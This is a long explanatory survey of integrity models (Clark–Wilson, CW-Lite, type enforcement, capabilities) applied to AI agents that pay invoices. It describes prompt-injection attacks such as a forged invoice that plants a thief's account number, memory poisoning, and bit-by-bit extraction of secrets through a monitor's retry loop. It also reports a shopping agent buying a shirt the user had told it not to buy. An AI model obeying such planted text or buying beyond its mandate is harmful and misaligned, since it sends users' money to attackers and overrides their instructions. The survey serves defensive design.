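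Few agent systems can reverse what they have done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found a way to do so in only 27 of the 435 works it covered. Restarting can add to the damage. If the computer fails after sending a payment but before recording it, an agent that repeats the step may pay twice. Cordon gives each outgoing action a unique key so that it can recognise a repeat. After a crash, it resends an action that may already have gone out only if there is evidence that the earlier attempt failed. Otherwise, it leaves a record for someone to investigate.

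## Turning untrusted input into trusted data

The amount on a supplier's invoice arrives in an email, at the lowest integrity level, and has to end up in the payment ledger, at the highest. The same goes for anything a customer types into a form. Security researchers use the term "endorsement" for deliberately raising data to a higher integrity level.

Strict integrity has no rule for endorsement, so a system that follows it must exempt a trusted process, and the model sets no conditions on what that process does. Clark and Wilson objected that this left an everyday business operation outside the model, and they added certification rule C5 to cover it. Under C5, a transformation procedure (TP) that takes an unconstrained data item (UDI) as input must make only valid changes, or none, for any possible value of the UDI.

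C5 is demanding because it covers "any possible value" of the input. Suppose a payment program reads an amount from a form. Reviewers have to consider 4800, −4800, an empty field, ten pages of text, and 4.800, which a German supplier may write for €4,800 and a British program may read as €4.80. The program can accept the clear positive amounts and reject everything else. Trying a thousand sample inputs isn't enough, because the next input may be different, so reviewers have to reason through every case.

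### Filtering only where strangers can write

Few organisations ever did this work. Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer (2006), in *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, observed that the burden of formally verifying programs had left most widely used systems with no check on information flow at all. They proposed a weaker rule, CW-Lite, which depends on how each program receives its input. An interface, in their sense, is a point in the code that opens an input, such as a file or a network connection. The models differ in what they require of these interfaces:

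- Under Biba's strict policy, a program may take input only from subjects at its own level or above.
- Under Clark–Wilson, every interface must filter its input, because the programmer can't know which inputs will be trustworthy on a particular computer.
- Under CW-Lite, an interface must filter only if a less trusted subject can write to it.

Formally, if information flows from subject *sᵢ* to subject *s* through an interface that does not filter, then *il(s) ≤ il(sᵢ)*.

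To enforce this, Shankar and his co-authors modified SELinux, a Linux security module that permits only the accesses listed in its policy. They gave each process two sets of permissions. The default set allows input only from trusted subjects, and a wider set applies at filtering interfaces, which the developer marks in the source code. A separate tool then searches the policy for unfiltered flows from untrusted subjects to trusted ones. It checks only direct flows, because any indirect path from an untrusted subject to a trusted one must include one.

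Shankar and colleagues tried this on OpenSSH, which lets people log in to a computer over a network. The default policy gave OpenSSH's privileged parts many permissions they didn't need. For example, those parts could read terminal devices that 200 untrusted subjects could write to, although a different part of OpenSSH handled the terminal. After the researchers removed these permissions, only three interfaces had to check the content of untrusted input.

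A company could make the same inventory for its agent, listing every tool that returns text a stranger may have written and removing those the job doesn't need. The filters would have to act before the text reaches the model, because everything ends up in one context. But CW-Lite establishes only that a filter exists. The tool accepts the developer's mark without examining the filter's code, so an invoice filter that lets everything through would pass.

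### Who may decide on an upgrade

An upgrade is an exception to the information-flow rules, so an attacker who can influence it can bypass them. Researchers first worked this out for secrecy, where the exception is declassification, the deliberate release of secret data. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic call declassification robust if attackers can't affect what a program releases or whether it releases anything.

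One example is a program that publishes a secret *z* if a condition *x* holds. An attacker who can change *x* controls whether the program publishes a secret, and one who can copy a different secret into *z* controls which secret it publishes. An attacker who can do neither learns no more by interfering with the program than by watching it.

This condition is too strict for many useful programs. A password checker has to reveal whether a guess was right, and a stranger supplies the guess. The programmer therefore has to endorse the guess by stating in the code that this untrusted value may be treated as trusted.

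Earlier programming languages of this kind did not restrict which secrets an endorsed value could contain. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) illustrates the danger with a sealed-bid auction. Alice and Bob each send a bid to an auctioneer. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but he can submit "Alice's bid plus one", have the auctioneer endorse it as his own, and win by the smallest possible margin.

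Their remedy, transparent endorsement, lets a program endorse a value only if the party who supplied it could have read it. Bob's bid contains information about Alice's bid that Bob can't read, so the auctioneer must not endorse Bob's bid. Nonmalleable information flow combines this rule with robust declassification.

The same trick could work on an agent that collects price quotations. A supplier might write that its price is €50 below the lowest offer received so far. If the agent calculates that price and records it as the supplier's quotation, it has endorsed a number the supplier couldn't have known.

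Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, define all these properties in the same way, by comparing a real attacker with a weaker one. Let ⟦*p* | *A*⟧ be everything that program *p* outputs and attacker *A* reveals when they run together. The program has the property if for every real attacker *A* there is a weaker attacker *A′* such that

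⟦*p* | *A*⟧ ≈ ⟦*p* | *A′*⟧

The real attacker's extra powers then bring no advantage. The properties differ only in the powers of the weaker attacker:

| Property | Can the weaker attacker change untrusted data? | Can it read public data? |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference (no improper flow at all) | No | No |
| Robust declassification | No | Yes |
| Transparent endorsement | Only to values it supplies itself | No |
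| Nonmalleable information flow | Only to values it supplies itself | Yes |

The auction fails the last test because the weaker Bob has to name a number, and he can't name one that always beats a bid he hasn't seen.

Kanniwadi and Myers also designed a type system, a set of checks on a program's code before it runs. They proved by computer that if a program passes, a powerful attacker can do no more than one who only supplies values at endorsement statements and reads the results of declassification statements. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on those statements. The theorem covers programs in a small language and doesn't apply inside an AI model. But it supports tracking labels throughout the software around the model and closely reviewing the few places that raise them.

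This works only if reviewers can find those places. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, criticise FIDES for letting small answers past a policy in a way that makes an intended exception hard to tell from a leak. Their own language for writing agents makes endorsement an explicit operation, and they proved that endorsing data in it doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. On the banking tasks in AgentDojo, attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score.

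The theory rules out letting the invoice agent decide whether to endorse an account number after reading the email that supplied it. A stranger could write "Finance has approved the new account" in that email, and would then influence both the value and the decision to endorse it. The decision has to come from a source the email can't influence, and agent designers have tried several ways to arrange that.

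### Answers too small to hold an instruction

One way, which FIDES and APPA offer in some form, is to let the model that reads the email return only a number, a date or a choice from a list. An answer with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, as in these examples:

| Answer | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the invoice quotes a purchase order | 2 | 1 |
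| Which of 200 approved suppliers sent it | 200 | 7.6 |
| An amount in cents, up to €20,000 | 2,000,000 | 20.9 |
| A ten-digit account number | 10,000,000,000 | 33.2 |

None of these can hold a sentence telling the agent to change the supplier master file. But a thief needs only a ten-digit account number, so that number should come from the master file and not from the model.

Software can also combine small answers into a larger one, and thirty-four yes-or-no answers are enough to encode a ten-digit number. Garby and colleagues describe a similar problem with secrets in CaMeL. Its monitor runs inside an ordinary, untracked retry loop, and each attempt reveals whether the policy blocked it. An attacker who can repeat the attempt can extract a secret one bit at a time. A company should therefore limit the number of questions as well as the size of each answer.

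### A signed release for one value

Some facts, such as the amount, often have to come from the invoice itself. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, let them through one value at a time. An untrusted value may fill a protected field only with a release, which is a record signed by an issuer that the company trusts for this purpose. For the €4,800, the release would specify:

- the user, the agent and the task
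- the email that the amount came from, with a digest, a short code that changes if the source does
- the field, the tool and the operation that may use the amount
- the exact value, and a condition it must meet, such as a range
- an expiry time

The release names the exact value so that an attacker can't use a release for €4,800 to justify another amount in the range, and it names the task so that the release can't be used in a different workflow. The prototype's example covers amounts from 1 to 20,000 cents, so the company would need to raise the €200 limit to pay this invoice.

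A program can also change a value after it has been approved. In Zheng and Yang's example, a policy check approves a payment to a stored name for a merchant. Another component, which has to replace the name with a bank account, substitutes the attacker's account. The component's signature is genuine, and a permit issued afterwards would match the attacker's account exactly. Continuity therefore requires a trusted directory to sign a statement that this name stands for this account. The faulty component can't forge that statement.

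Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, tested the system against 2,560 attacks. None completed a harmful action, whereas 65.6% did against the best partial combination of controls. The system completed all 700 legitimate tasks, 300 of which needed a release, and sent all 200 tasks that lacked a needed release for further approval. The tests used no language model, and the attacks were variations on 32 faults that Zheng and Yang had designed. The results show that the program follows its own rules, but not that attacks would rarely succeed in real use.

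The thief's account number could still get a release. If the issuer's only condition is that the number be well formed, the issuer will sign it, and Continuity will deliver the money to the thief. Zheng and Yang acknowledge that their system can't correct an issuer's mistake. The directory would stop this payment because it has no entry linking the supplier to the new account.

### Asking a person

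*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a confirmation gate, where a person or a second model approves or refuses each value. The planning model never receives untrusted text from memory, only a handle that stands for it. When the planner calls a sensitive tool with a handle, the gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. Approval endorses that value for that tool.

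Two computer-checked theorems describe what this achieves, assuming that the gate displays values accurately and that the labels are correct:

- Every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or a value that the reviewer approved exactly as it stands, for that tool.
- If two runs differ only in their hidden untrusted text, and the displays and the reviewer's decisions are the same, the agent behaves the same way.

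An attacker can therefore influence the agent only through what the reviewer sees. Hiding text by making it white on a white background does not work, because the gate shows the reviewer the value itself.

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants an attack in an agent's memory during one session and triggers it in a later one. Against agents with no defence and a common kind of searchable memory, attacks succeeded between 0% and 80% of the time, depending on the model. With PerMIT using the agent's own model as the reviewer, no attack succeeded, and the agents scored between 79% and 90% on ordinary memory tasks.

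Even when the gate approved every request, attacks succeeded only 0% to 10% of the time. Most of the protection in these tests therefore came from keeping untrusted text away from the planner, rather than from good decisions at the gate. The tests had no human reviewers. One version simulated a user who is always right, and the others used language models, so the tests don't show how often a busy clerk would approve a false account number.

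For the forged invoice, the gate would show the clerk an account number labeled as coming from the supplier's email. A clerk who doesn't compare it with the master file will see only a plausible number beside a familiar name. Approval is tied to the value and the tool but isn't limited by purpose or time, so after a mistaken approval the agent could use the thief's account in later payments without asking again.

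Jiang and colleagues also let approvals accumulate across users, so once enough people have approved an item in a shared memory, everyone may use it without further checks. In their analysis, a false item was more likely to pass when reviewers tended to be wrong about the same items.

### Two independent sources

An attacker can make stored data look more trustworthy than it is. The agent may rewrite a stranger's text as its own note, a trusted tool may repeat the text, or the attacker may plant several items that agree with each other. The invoice campaign that Sublime Security observed used the last method by including an invented chain of replies. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) addresses these methods by counting only independent confirmations.

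Louck's system records where each item came from at the moment of storage. It takes the origin from the channel, such as an email or the user's own prompt, and ignores anything the text claims about itself. As in SPA and ClawMMU, everything derived from untrusted data remains untrusted. Such a value can determine a payment only in one of two cases:

- At least two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as the company's own register and the bank.
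- The user authorises this exact payment. The authorisation covers the tool, the payee and the amount, and works only once.

For the first option, two sources count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities and administrators and do not draw on the same underlying data. The second option is stricter than PerMIT's approval because it becomes void if the payee or the amount changes.

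Louck tested eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with attacks that disguised where data came from. The attacks succeeded 68% of the time without a defence and never with the system, which also allowed every legitimate action that two sources had confirmed. In another set of tests, no attacks succeeded even without the confirmation rule, but removing it cut the share of completed tasks from 96% to 77%. A safe way to endorse data therefore recovered much of the work that strict labels would have blocked.

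Further tests let the attacker take over some of the trusted sources:

| Sources the attacker controls | Confirmations required | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0% |
| Two independent ones | 2 | 67% |
| Two independent ones | 3 | 0% |
| Two with the same administrator, without the independence check | 2 | 67% |
| Two with the same administrator, with the independence check | 2 | 0% |

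These results depend on the system knowing which sources are independent. They also come from scenarios in which Louck supplied the confirming sources. Louck leaves open how often a real company would have two such sources for a routine payment. When a company doesn't have them, a person has to approve the payment.

### Whose account is it?

The forged invoice asks for €4,800, which is positive, within the limit and equal to the purchase order. The account number has the right length and check digits because it belongs to a real account. The only false statement is that the account is the supplier's, and checking the email's form cannot reveal that. C5 likewise keeps the ledger valid, but the ledger's agreement with the facts it describes, called external consistency, depends on outside evidence.

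That evidence has to come from someone who knows the fact, through a channel that the thief doesn't control. The company could use:

- the master file, if staff checked the account when they first approved the supplier. A mismatch is a reason to stop, though it doesn't prove fraud, because suppliers do change banks.
- the supplier, if a clerk calls a phone number that was on file before the email arrived. Calling the number on the invoice may reach the thief.
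- the bank, if it can confirm the name of the account holder. A thief may have opened an account under a similar name, so a match alone isn't conclusive.

The amount needs evidence as well, because an honest supplier's invoice for goods that never arrived would pass every check on the account. The purchase order shows what the company agreed to pay, and a record from whoever received the goods shows that the supplier delivered them.

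Two of these sources together are much stronger than one, provided they don't rest on the same evidence. If a clerk copies the new account number from the email into the master file, and the agent then compares the invoice with that file, the numbers will match, but the match adds no evidence beyond the email. The company can avoid this by treating a change of bank details as a separate operation that takes effect only after a call to the supplier.

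## Binding users to programs and programs to data

A certified payment program can still do harm if anyone in the company may start it. Clark and Wilson's rule E2 therefore requires the system to keep a list of permitted combinations. Each entry, usually called an access triple, names a user, a transformation procedure (TP) and the constrained data items (CDIs) that the TP may work on for that user:

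*(user, TP, (CDI₁, CDI₂, …))*

The system refuses any run that no entry covers. For the invoices, the company might have two entries:

| User | Procedure | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Record invoice | Payment ledger |
| Manager | Release payment | Payment ledger |

The clerk and the manager can both change the ledger, but the clerk can only add debts and the manager can only pay them. Permissions that link users directly to data can't express this difference. If the company gave both write access to the ledger, the clerk could also release payments or change the figures in a text editor.

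### Why two lists of pairs are weaker

A system could instead keep two lists, one of the programs each user may run and one of the data each program may change. For the clerk and the manager, this works as well as triples. It fails when two people need to run the same program on different data.

Suppose the company has offices in Dublin and Lyon, each with its own manager and ledger. Both managers may run the payment program, and the program may change both ledgers, so the Dublin manager can pay bills from the Lyon ledger. Two lists allow user *u* to run program *p* on data *d* whenever *(u, p)* is on one list and *(p, d)* is on the other. The lists allow the same access as the triples only if everyone who may run a given program may use it on the same data.

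In a paper that Katzke and Ruthberg reprint, William Murray found the same condition in AAS, a business system older than the Clark–Wilson model. AAS kept two lists and was designed so that a program's data were normally the same for all its users. When users needed different data, the program itself looked up the user's department and limited the data. This works, but it moves the restriction from the system's permissions into the program, where reviewers have to certify it.

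Ordinary Unix has a similar limitation. *Integrity Policies* (2009), a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, describes how to build triples from Unix file permissions. Each TP belongs to an account that nobody can log in to, and it runs with that account's permissions. Only a chosen group of users may start the TP, and only the TP's account may change the data. To keep the Dublin manager out of the Lyon ledger, the company needs two copies of the payment program, each with its own account. Even then, the administrator's account, root, can act as any other account, so Unix can't separate the people who certify programs from the people who run them.

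### Can a lattice do the same job?

The labels in the Bell–LaPadula and Biba models form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels have a highest label below both and a lowest label above both. Before Clark and Wilson, Lipner tried to meet a company's needs with such labels in *Non-Discretionary Controls for Commercial Applications* (1982). He wanted users to run existing programs without writing their own, and programmers to work away from the live data. Moving a program into live use would require a special process that the company controlled and audited.

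His model gave every subject and object both a secrecy label and an integrity label. The Illinois slides list them in full, and these are the most important ones:

| Subject or object | Secrecy category | Integrity class | Integrity category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Production | Low | Production |
| Application developers | Development | Low | Development |
| Live data | Production | Low | Production |
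| Live programs | Production | Operational | Production |
| Software tools | None | Operational | Development |

Ordinary users can read and change live data because their labels match the data's. They can run live programs but can't alter them, because the programs have a higher integrity class. They can't use the software tools to write programs, because the tools are in a different integrity category. Developers can use the tools but can't reach the live data. Only system controllers can move a finished program into production, using a special privilege to change its label.

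The clerk and the manager are both ordinary users in this scheme, so either can run any live program on any live data. Clark and Wilson objected that labels could not specify which programs may change which data. They wrote that a lattice model "is not sufficient to characterize" integrity policies and that businesses need separate mechanisms.

Theodore Lee, of the company Trusted Information Systems, disagreed. In a paper that Katzke and Ruthberg also reprint, he used Biba's categories but dropped the levels. Each person's role gets a category, such as *clerk*, and so does each kind of protected data, such as *ledger*. No person ever receives a data category. Only transactions do, and each transaction has two labels: *v-min*, the categories it requires of its input, and *a-max*, the categories it may change. A transaction *s* then follows two rules:

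- It may modify object *o* only if *label(o) ⊆ a-max(s)*.
- It may read object *o* only if *v-min(s) ⊆ label(o)* or *a-max(s) ⊆ label(o)*.

The program that records invoices would have *v-min* = {clerk} and *a-max* = {ledger}, so it can accept the clerk's input and write to the ledger. The clerk can't write to the ledger directly, because the clerk's label doesn't include *ledger*. The payment program would have *v-min* = {manager}, so it can't accept input from the clerk. Another category protects the programs, and nobody can log in with it.

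Lee's scheme therefore answers the objection about programs and data, but it can't distinguish between people in the same role. Nash and Poland's *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990) shows why this matters with the example of a purchasing department, where clerks usually enter invoices and purchasing officers verify them. During a backlog, officers may enter invoices too, but they must not verify the ones they entered. Under Lee's labels, the company must either bar officers from entering any invoices or let them verify their own entries. To bar each officer from verifying just their own entries, the company needs the full triple.

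William Shockley's design does check individuals. Whenever a transaction starts, it compares the user, the program and the data with the list of triples, and creates a process that lasts only for that transaction. Nash and Poland accepted that this could enforce the purchasing rule. But they pointed out that an auditor would rely mainly on the initial check, which is an addition to the lattice, so the design supports Clark and Wilson's claim that businesses need a separate mechanism.

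Karger's *Implementing commercial data integrity with secure capabilities* (1988) uses capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and specify what the holder may do with it. (CaMeL uses the same word for its tags.) The invoice program could hold a capability for the ledger, while the clerk held only one for the program. Karger's design also needs mechanisms beyond labels, since it combines capabilities with access control lists, which record who may use each object. According to Nash and Poland, this combination could also enforce their rule.

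The lattice can therefore protect programs and tie them to kinds of data, but it can't by itself determine whether a particular officer may verify a particular invoice. Programs that raise data to a higher integrity level were also a problem. In *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity*, Karger, Austel and Toll (2000) found that people had always viewed such programs as "annoying exceptions", and modified Biba's lattice to include them in the model.

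### Type enforcement and SELinux

Earl Boebert and Richard Kain proposed an alternative called type enforcement, which needs no ordering of labels. Each process belongs to a domain and each object has a type, and a table states what each domain may do to each type. For the invoices, part of the table might be:

| Domain | Incoming email | Checked invoices | Payment ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checker | Read | Write | No access |
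| Invoice recorder | No access | Read | Write |

Data from an email can reach the ledger only through the checker. A lattice can't enforce this route because its ordering is transitive. If the labels let data move from email to checked invoices, and from there to the ledger, they also let it move from email straight to the ledger. With type enforcement, the company can certify the checker and be sure that nothing bypasses it, provided the table is correct.

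Honeywell used the idea in LOCK, a US government-sponsored secure computer with specially designed hardware. At the 1987 workshop, Boebert showed how LOCK could implement the Clark–Wilson rules by allowing only a chosen program to access its own data.

Type enforcement reached ordinary computers through SELinux, which the US National Security Agency released in 2000 and which later became part of the standard Linux kernel. Several Linux distributions turn it on by default, and Android uses it to confine apps and system services. An administrator could write the second row of the table roughly like this:

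```
allow recorder_t checked_invoice_t:file read;
allow recorder_t ledger_t:file { read write };
```

These rules bind even processes that run as root. A program running as root in the recorder's domain still can't read the email.

SELinux controls people less directly than programs. Its policy links users to roles, and roles to the domains they may enter, which again gives separate permissions instead of triples. The Dublin and Lyon managers would need separate domains for the same payment program. A full policy also has many thousands of rules, which makes them hard to keep narrow. SELinux's default policy contained the unneeded permissions that Shankar and colleagues found for OpenSSH.

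### Progent: rules for each tool call

The arguments of a tool call often determine which data the tool will change, so a rule about both the tool and its arguments can do much of what a triple does. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that checks every tool call against a list of such rules. Each rule either allows or forbids calls to one tool, subject to conditions on the arguments. For example, the company could use these two rules to pay the €4,800 invoice:

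```
forbid send_money when not (recipient in [approved accounts])
allow  send_money when recipient == [supplier's account]
                  and amount <= 4800
```

The conditions can use comparisons, lists, text patterns, and the operators "and", "or" and "not". Progent checks the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. A rule can specify whether Progent responds to a blocked call by stopping the agent, asking the user, or returning an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

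The rules come from two sources. An organisation, a developer or a user can write general rules that stay fixed during every task, and nothing written later can override a prohibition among them. A language model writes the rules for the particular task, because people can't prepare a policy for every possible request. It works in four steps:

1. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes an initial policy. It hasn't yet seen any untrusted text.
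2. After each tool call, the model decides whether the policy may need to change. At this point it sees the call but not the result.
3. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can be satisfied, compares the two policies. If the new one allows no call that the old one blocked, Progent adopts it. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

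Progent adopts a new policy without approval only if the current policy already allows every call that the new one allows. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow between approvals, even if an attacker completely controls the model that writes the policies. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the remaining permissions are the right ones. Suppose the initial policy lets the agent send up to €4,800 to any account, and the forged invoice supplies the thief's account number. The model may narrow the policy to allow payments only to that account, and the solver will accept the change because it removes permissions. A fixed rule listing approved accounts would prevent this. But Progent's conditions can refer only to a call's arguments and fixed values, so the company would have to update the rule whenever the supplier master file changed.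 Narisetty and colleagues suggest that a monitor could also track where each argument came from, though it couldn't observe how the model turned untrusted text into an argument.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

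These results barely test monotonic confinement, because Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. They show mainly that GPT-4o wrote good policies. Without any updates, the initial policy cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. As with SPA's planner, most of the benefit came from a decision made before the model read any untrusted text. When Progent simulated a careful reviewer, no attack succeeded, but the simulation assumed that the reviewer would recognise and reject a malicious address. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a person would not have to review many.

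The main weakness is still the dependence on a policy writer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees rely on correct and complete policies, and that planted text may lead the update step to relax them. The solver prevents unapproved relaxations, so this danger depends on who approves the changes. The problem is harder for agents that browse the web. *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) points out that their policies depend on the structure of the page, which is mixed with the attacker's content.

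### An outside test

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both the agent and the policy writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three parts of AgentDojo and ran the whole study three times. They also designed an adaptive attack to get the policy writer to permit the harmful action by describing it as a necessary step that the user had already authorised.

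| | No defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Attack success, average** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |
| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues think its mild wording may have made the agent less likely to obey it, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They call the result one small data point because it covers one defence, one weak model and one handmade attack. They didn't try computer-optimised attacks or attacks that use only calls the policy already allows. The office tasks provided no evidence because the model ignored the planted instructions there even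 without a defence.

In the test, the protected agent also completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, drawbacks that did not appear in Shi and colleagues' results with GPT-4o. A small model probably writes poorer policies, which block legitimate calls as well as harmful ones. The researchers' company builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, so it has an interest in a good result, though it reported these drawbacks plainly.

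### Rules about paths

Progent checks each call separately, as two lists of pairs would. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking calls separately misses attacks that spread over several rounds of conversation or several agents. The paper's system, SEAgent, gives fixed labels to agents, tools and databases, and records how information moves between them. Its rules apply to whole paths, which they can allow, block or refer to the user. In the paper's benchmark tests, no attack succeeded, and the agents completed about as many tasks as unprotected ones.

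As in type enforcement, this can force an agent's data through an intermediate step. For example, the company could block any path from the email tool to the payment tool that doesn't pass through a lookup in the supplier master file. But SEAgent labels whole tools, so such a rule can't distinguish a stranger's invoice from a manager's instruction if the agent reads both with the same email tool.

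## Whose authority an agent acts on

An access triple protects the ledger only if the system knows which user is making the request. Clark and Wilson's rule E3 therefore requires the system to authenticate every user who tries to run a transformation procedure. If a manager logs in and starts the payment program, the user is the manager. If an agent starts it, there are at least four candidates:

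- the manager, who asked the agent to pay the invoice
- the agent, whose credentials the payment program checks
- the company that runs the agent and has to answer for what it does
- the author of the email, whose text may have determined the payee

A login can formally satisfy E3 without settling whose authority the agent acts on. If the agent has its own account, the payment program can confirm that the agent made the request, but not that anyone asked for the payment. If the agent uses the manager's login, every payment appears to come from the manager, including one that a stranger's email caused.

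### The confused deputy

The problem is older than AI agents. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file.

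Hardy pointed out that the code for writing the output was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have good reason to write there. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write.

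Access triples would have protected the billing file, because no triple would let an ordinary user run the compiler on it. The statistics file would still have been exposed, because every user's triple has to include it, so a user could name it as the place for debugging output.

The invoice agent is in the same position. It needs permission to pay suppliers from the company's account, and the forged invoice makes it use that permission to pay a thief. The thief supplies an account number, as the Tymshare user supplied a file name. Unlike that user, who had a right to run the compiler, the thief has no authority at all.

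Hardy's solution was capabilities, the unforgeable tokens that Karger later combined with access lists. A user would pass the compiler a token for the output file, and a user with no token for the billing file could not direct output there. The manager could likewise give the agent a token to pay €4,800 to one supplier, without giving it any general power to pay. An account number in an email would then have no effect, because no token goes with it.

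### Mandates and the Agent Payments Protocol

A mandate applies this idea to payments. It is a signed record of the payments a person has allowed, with limits such as the payee, the maximum amount and an expiry date. The payment system checks it before money moves. The agent carries the mandate but can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

Existing payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025, covers purchases that an agent makes instead. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the work among five roles, though one company may play several:

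| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds the goods and carries out the purchase |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user the terms and obtains a signature |
| Merchant | Sets the terms of the sale and completes it |
| Credential provider | Supplies the means of payment |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment |

The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. The trusted surface must not use a language model, and every role must run its checks in deterministic code.

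There are two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these items, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. UCP's *AP2 mandates*, from a commerce protocol that works with AP2, describes the first as protecting the business and the second as protecting the funds. When the user isn't present, a purchase goes like this:

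1. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which set limits on a future purchase without fixing its details.
2. The trusted surface shows the limits to the user, who signs them. The open mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. The agent assembles a purchase, and the merchant signs its terms.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. They contain a digest of the merchant's terms.
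5. The credential provider checks the signatures and confirms that the payment meets every limit the user set. It then releases a payment credential.
6. The merchant checks the checkout mandate in the same way and compares the digest with its own terms. The processor checks that the credential covers this purchase.
7. The merchant and the processor return receipts.

If the user is present, they see the exact purchase and sign the closed mandates themselves.

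This answers the question behind E3 with two signatures. The user's signature shows who set the limits, and the agent's shows which program chose the purchase. The author of an email has neither. If the manager's limits name the real supplier, terms signed by a thief will fail the check in step 5.

The protection depends on step 2, because the agent drafts the limits. If it has already read the forged invoice, the draft may contain the thief's account, and the manager has to notice. Another rule says the agent may not present an open mandate a second time unless the first attempt was rejected. Since the agent may be the attacker, a careful credential provider would also have to refuse the second use itself.

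### Provable Authority

A valid signature doesn't show that the person who signed still has the power to approve payments. A manager might sign a mandate on Monday and lose that power on Tuesday by moving to another department. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol that checks whether the signer still has it. They work for ChainIT, and the paper describes the company's own product and reports no tests.

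In their design, an agent has no authority of its own. A person with authority grants it a narrower one, limited by purpose, payee, type of payment, amount per payment, total amount and period. The record of the grant is permanent, but it proves only that somebody made the grant. The system checks at each payment whether the grant still applies:

1. The agent proposes a payment.
2. A deterministic rules engine tests the proposal against the grant, the company's policy and current evidence about the payee.
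3. The system reserves the amount against the agent's limit.
4. It issues a short-lived credential for this exact transaction. The credential contains a digest of the payer, payee, amount and other details.
5. The payment system uses up the credential as it pays. If any detail has changed, the digest no longer matches and the payment fails.

Step 3 prevents two payments from relying on the same balance. If the agent may spend €5,000 a day and starts payments of €4,800 and €3,000 at the same moment, only €200 is left when the second payment is checked.

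Within its limits, the agent pays without asking anyone. A person with authority of their own must approve the exact transaction, using a biometric check, if it involves a new payee, a changed destination, a higher amount or an irreversible payment method. The forged invoice would therefore reach a person, because it changes the supplier's bank account, but that person would still have to find out whether the new account is the supplier's. The approval covers only that payment, whereas an approval in PerMIT remains valid for later payments.

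### Unwanted purchases within the limits

In a dispute, AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and each company saw. Such records may be accurate and still not help the user. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge, but nothing links the charge to the task. The retailer may have seen a valid access token that the user approved weeks earlier.

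The article proposes turning each request into limits that the user approves and the other companies can then enforce. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, but it would not expressly require records that link up across companies.

Task-specific limits would stop the agent from buying the shirt, but they would not help a user who allowed a purchase under $30 and received a shirt they didn't want. Similarly, if the manager's mandate allows up to €4,800, a supplier can charge €4,800 for goods it lists at €4,000. Every signature is valid, and the records would mainly help the supplier, since they prove that the manager allowed the amount.

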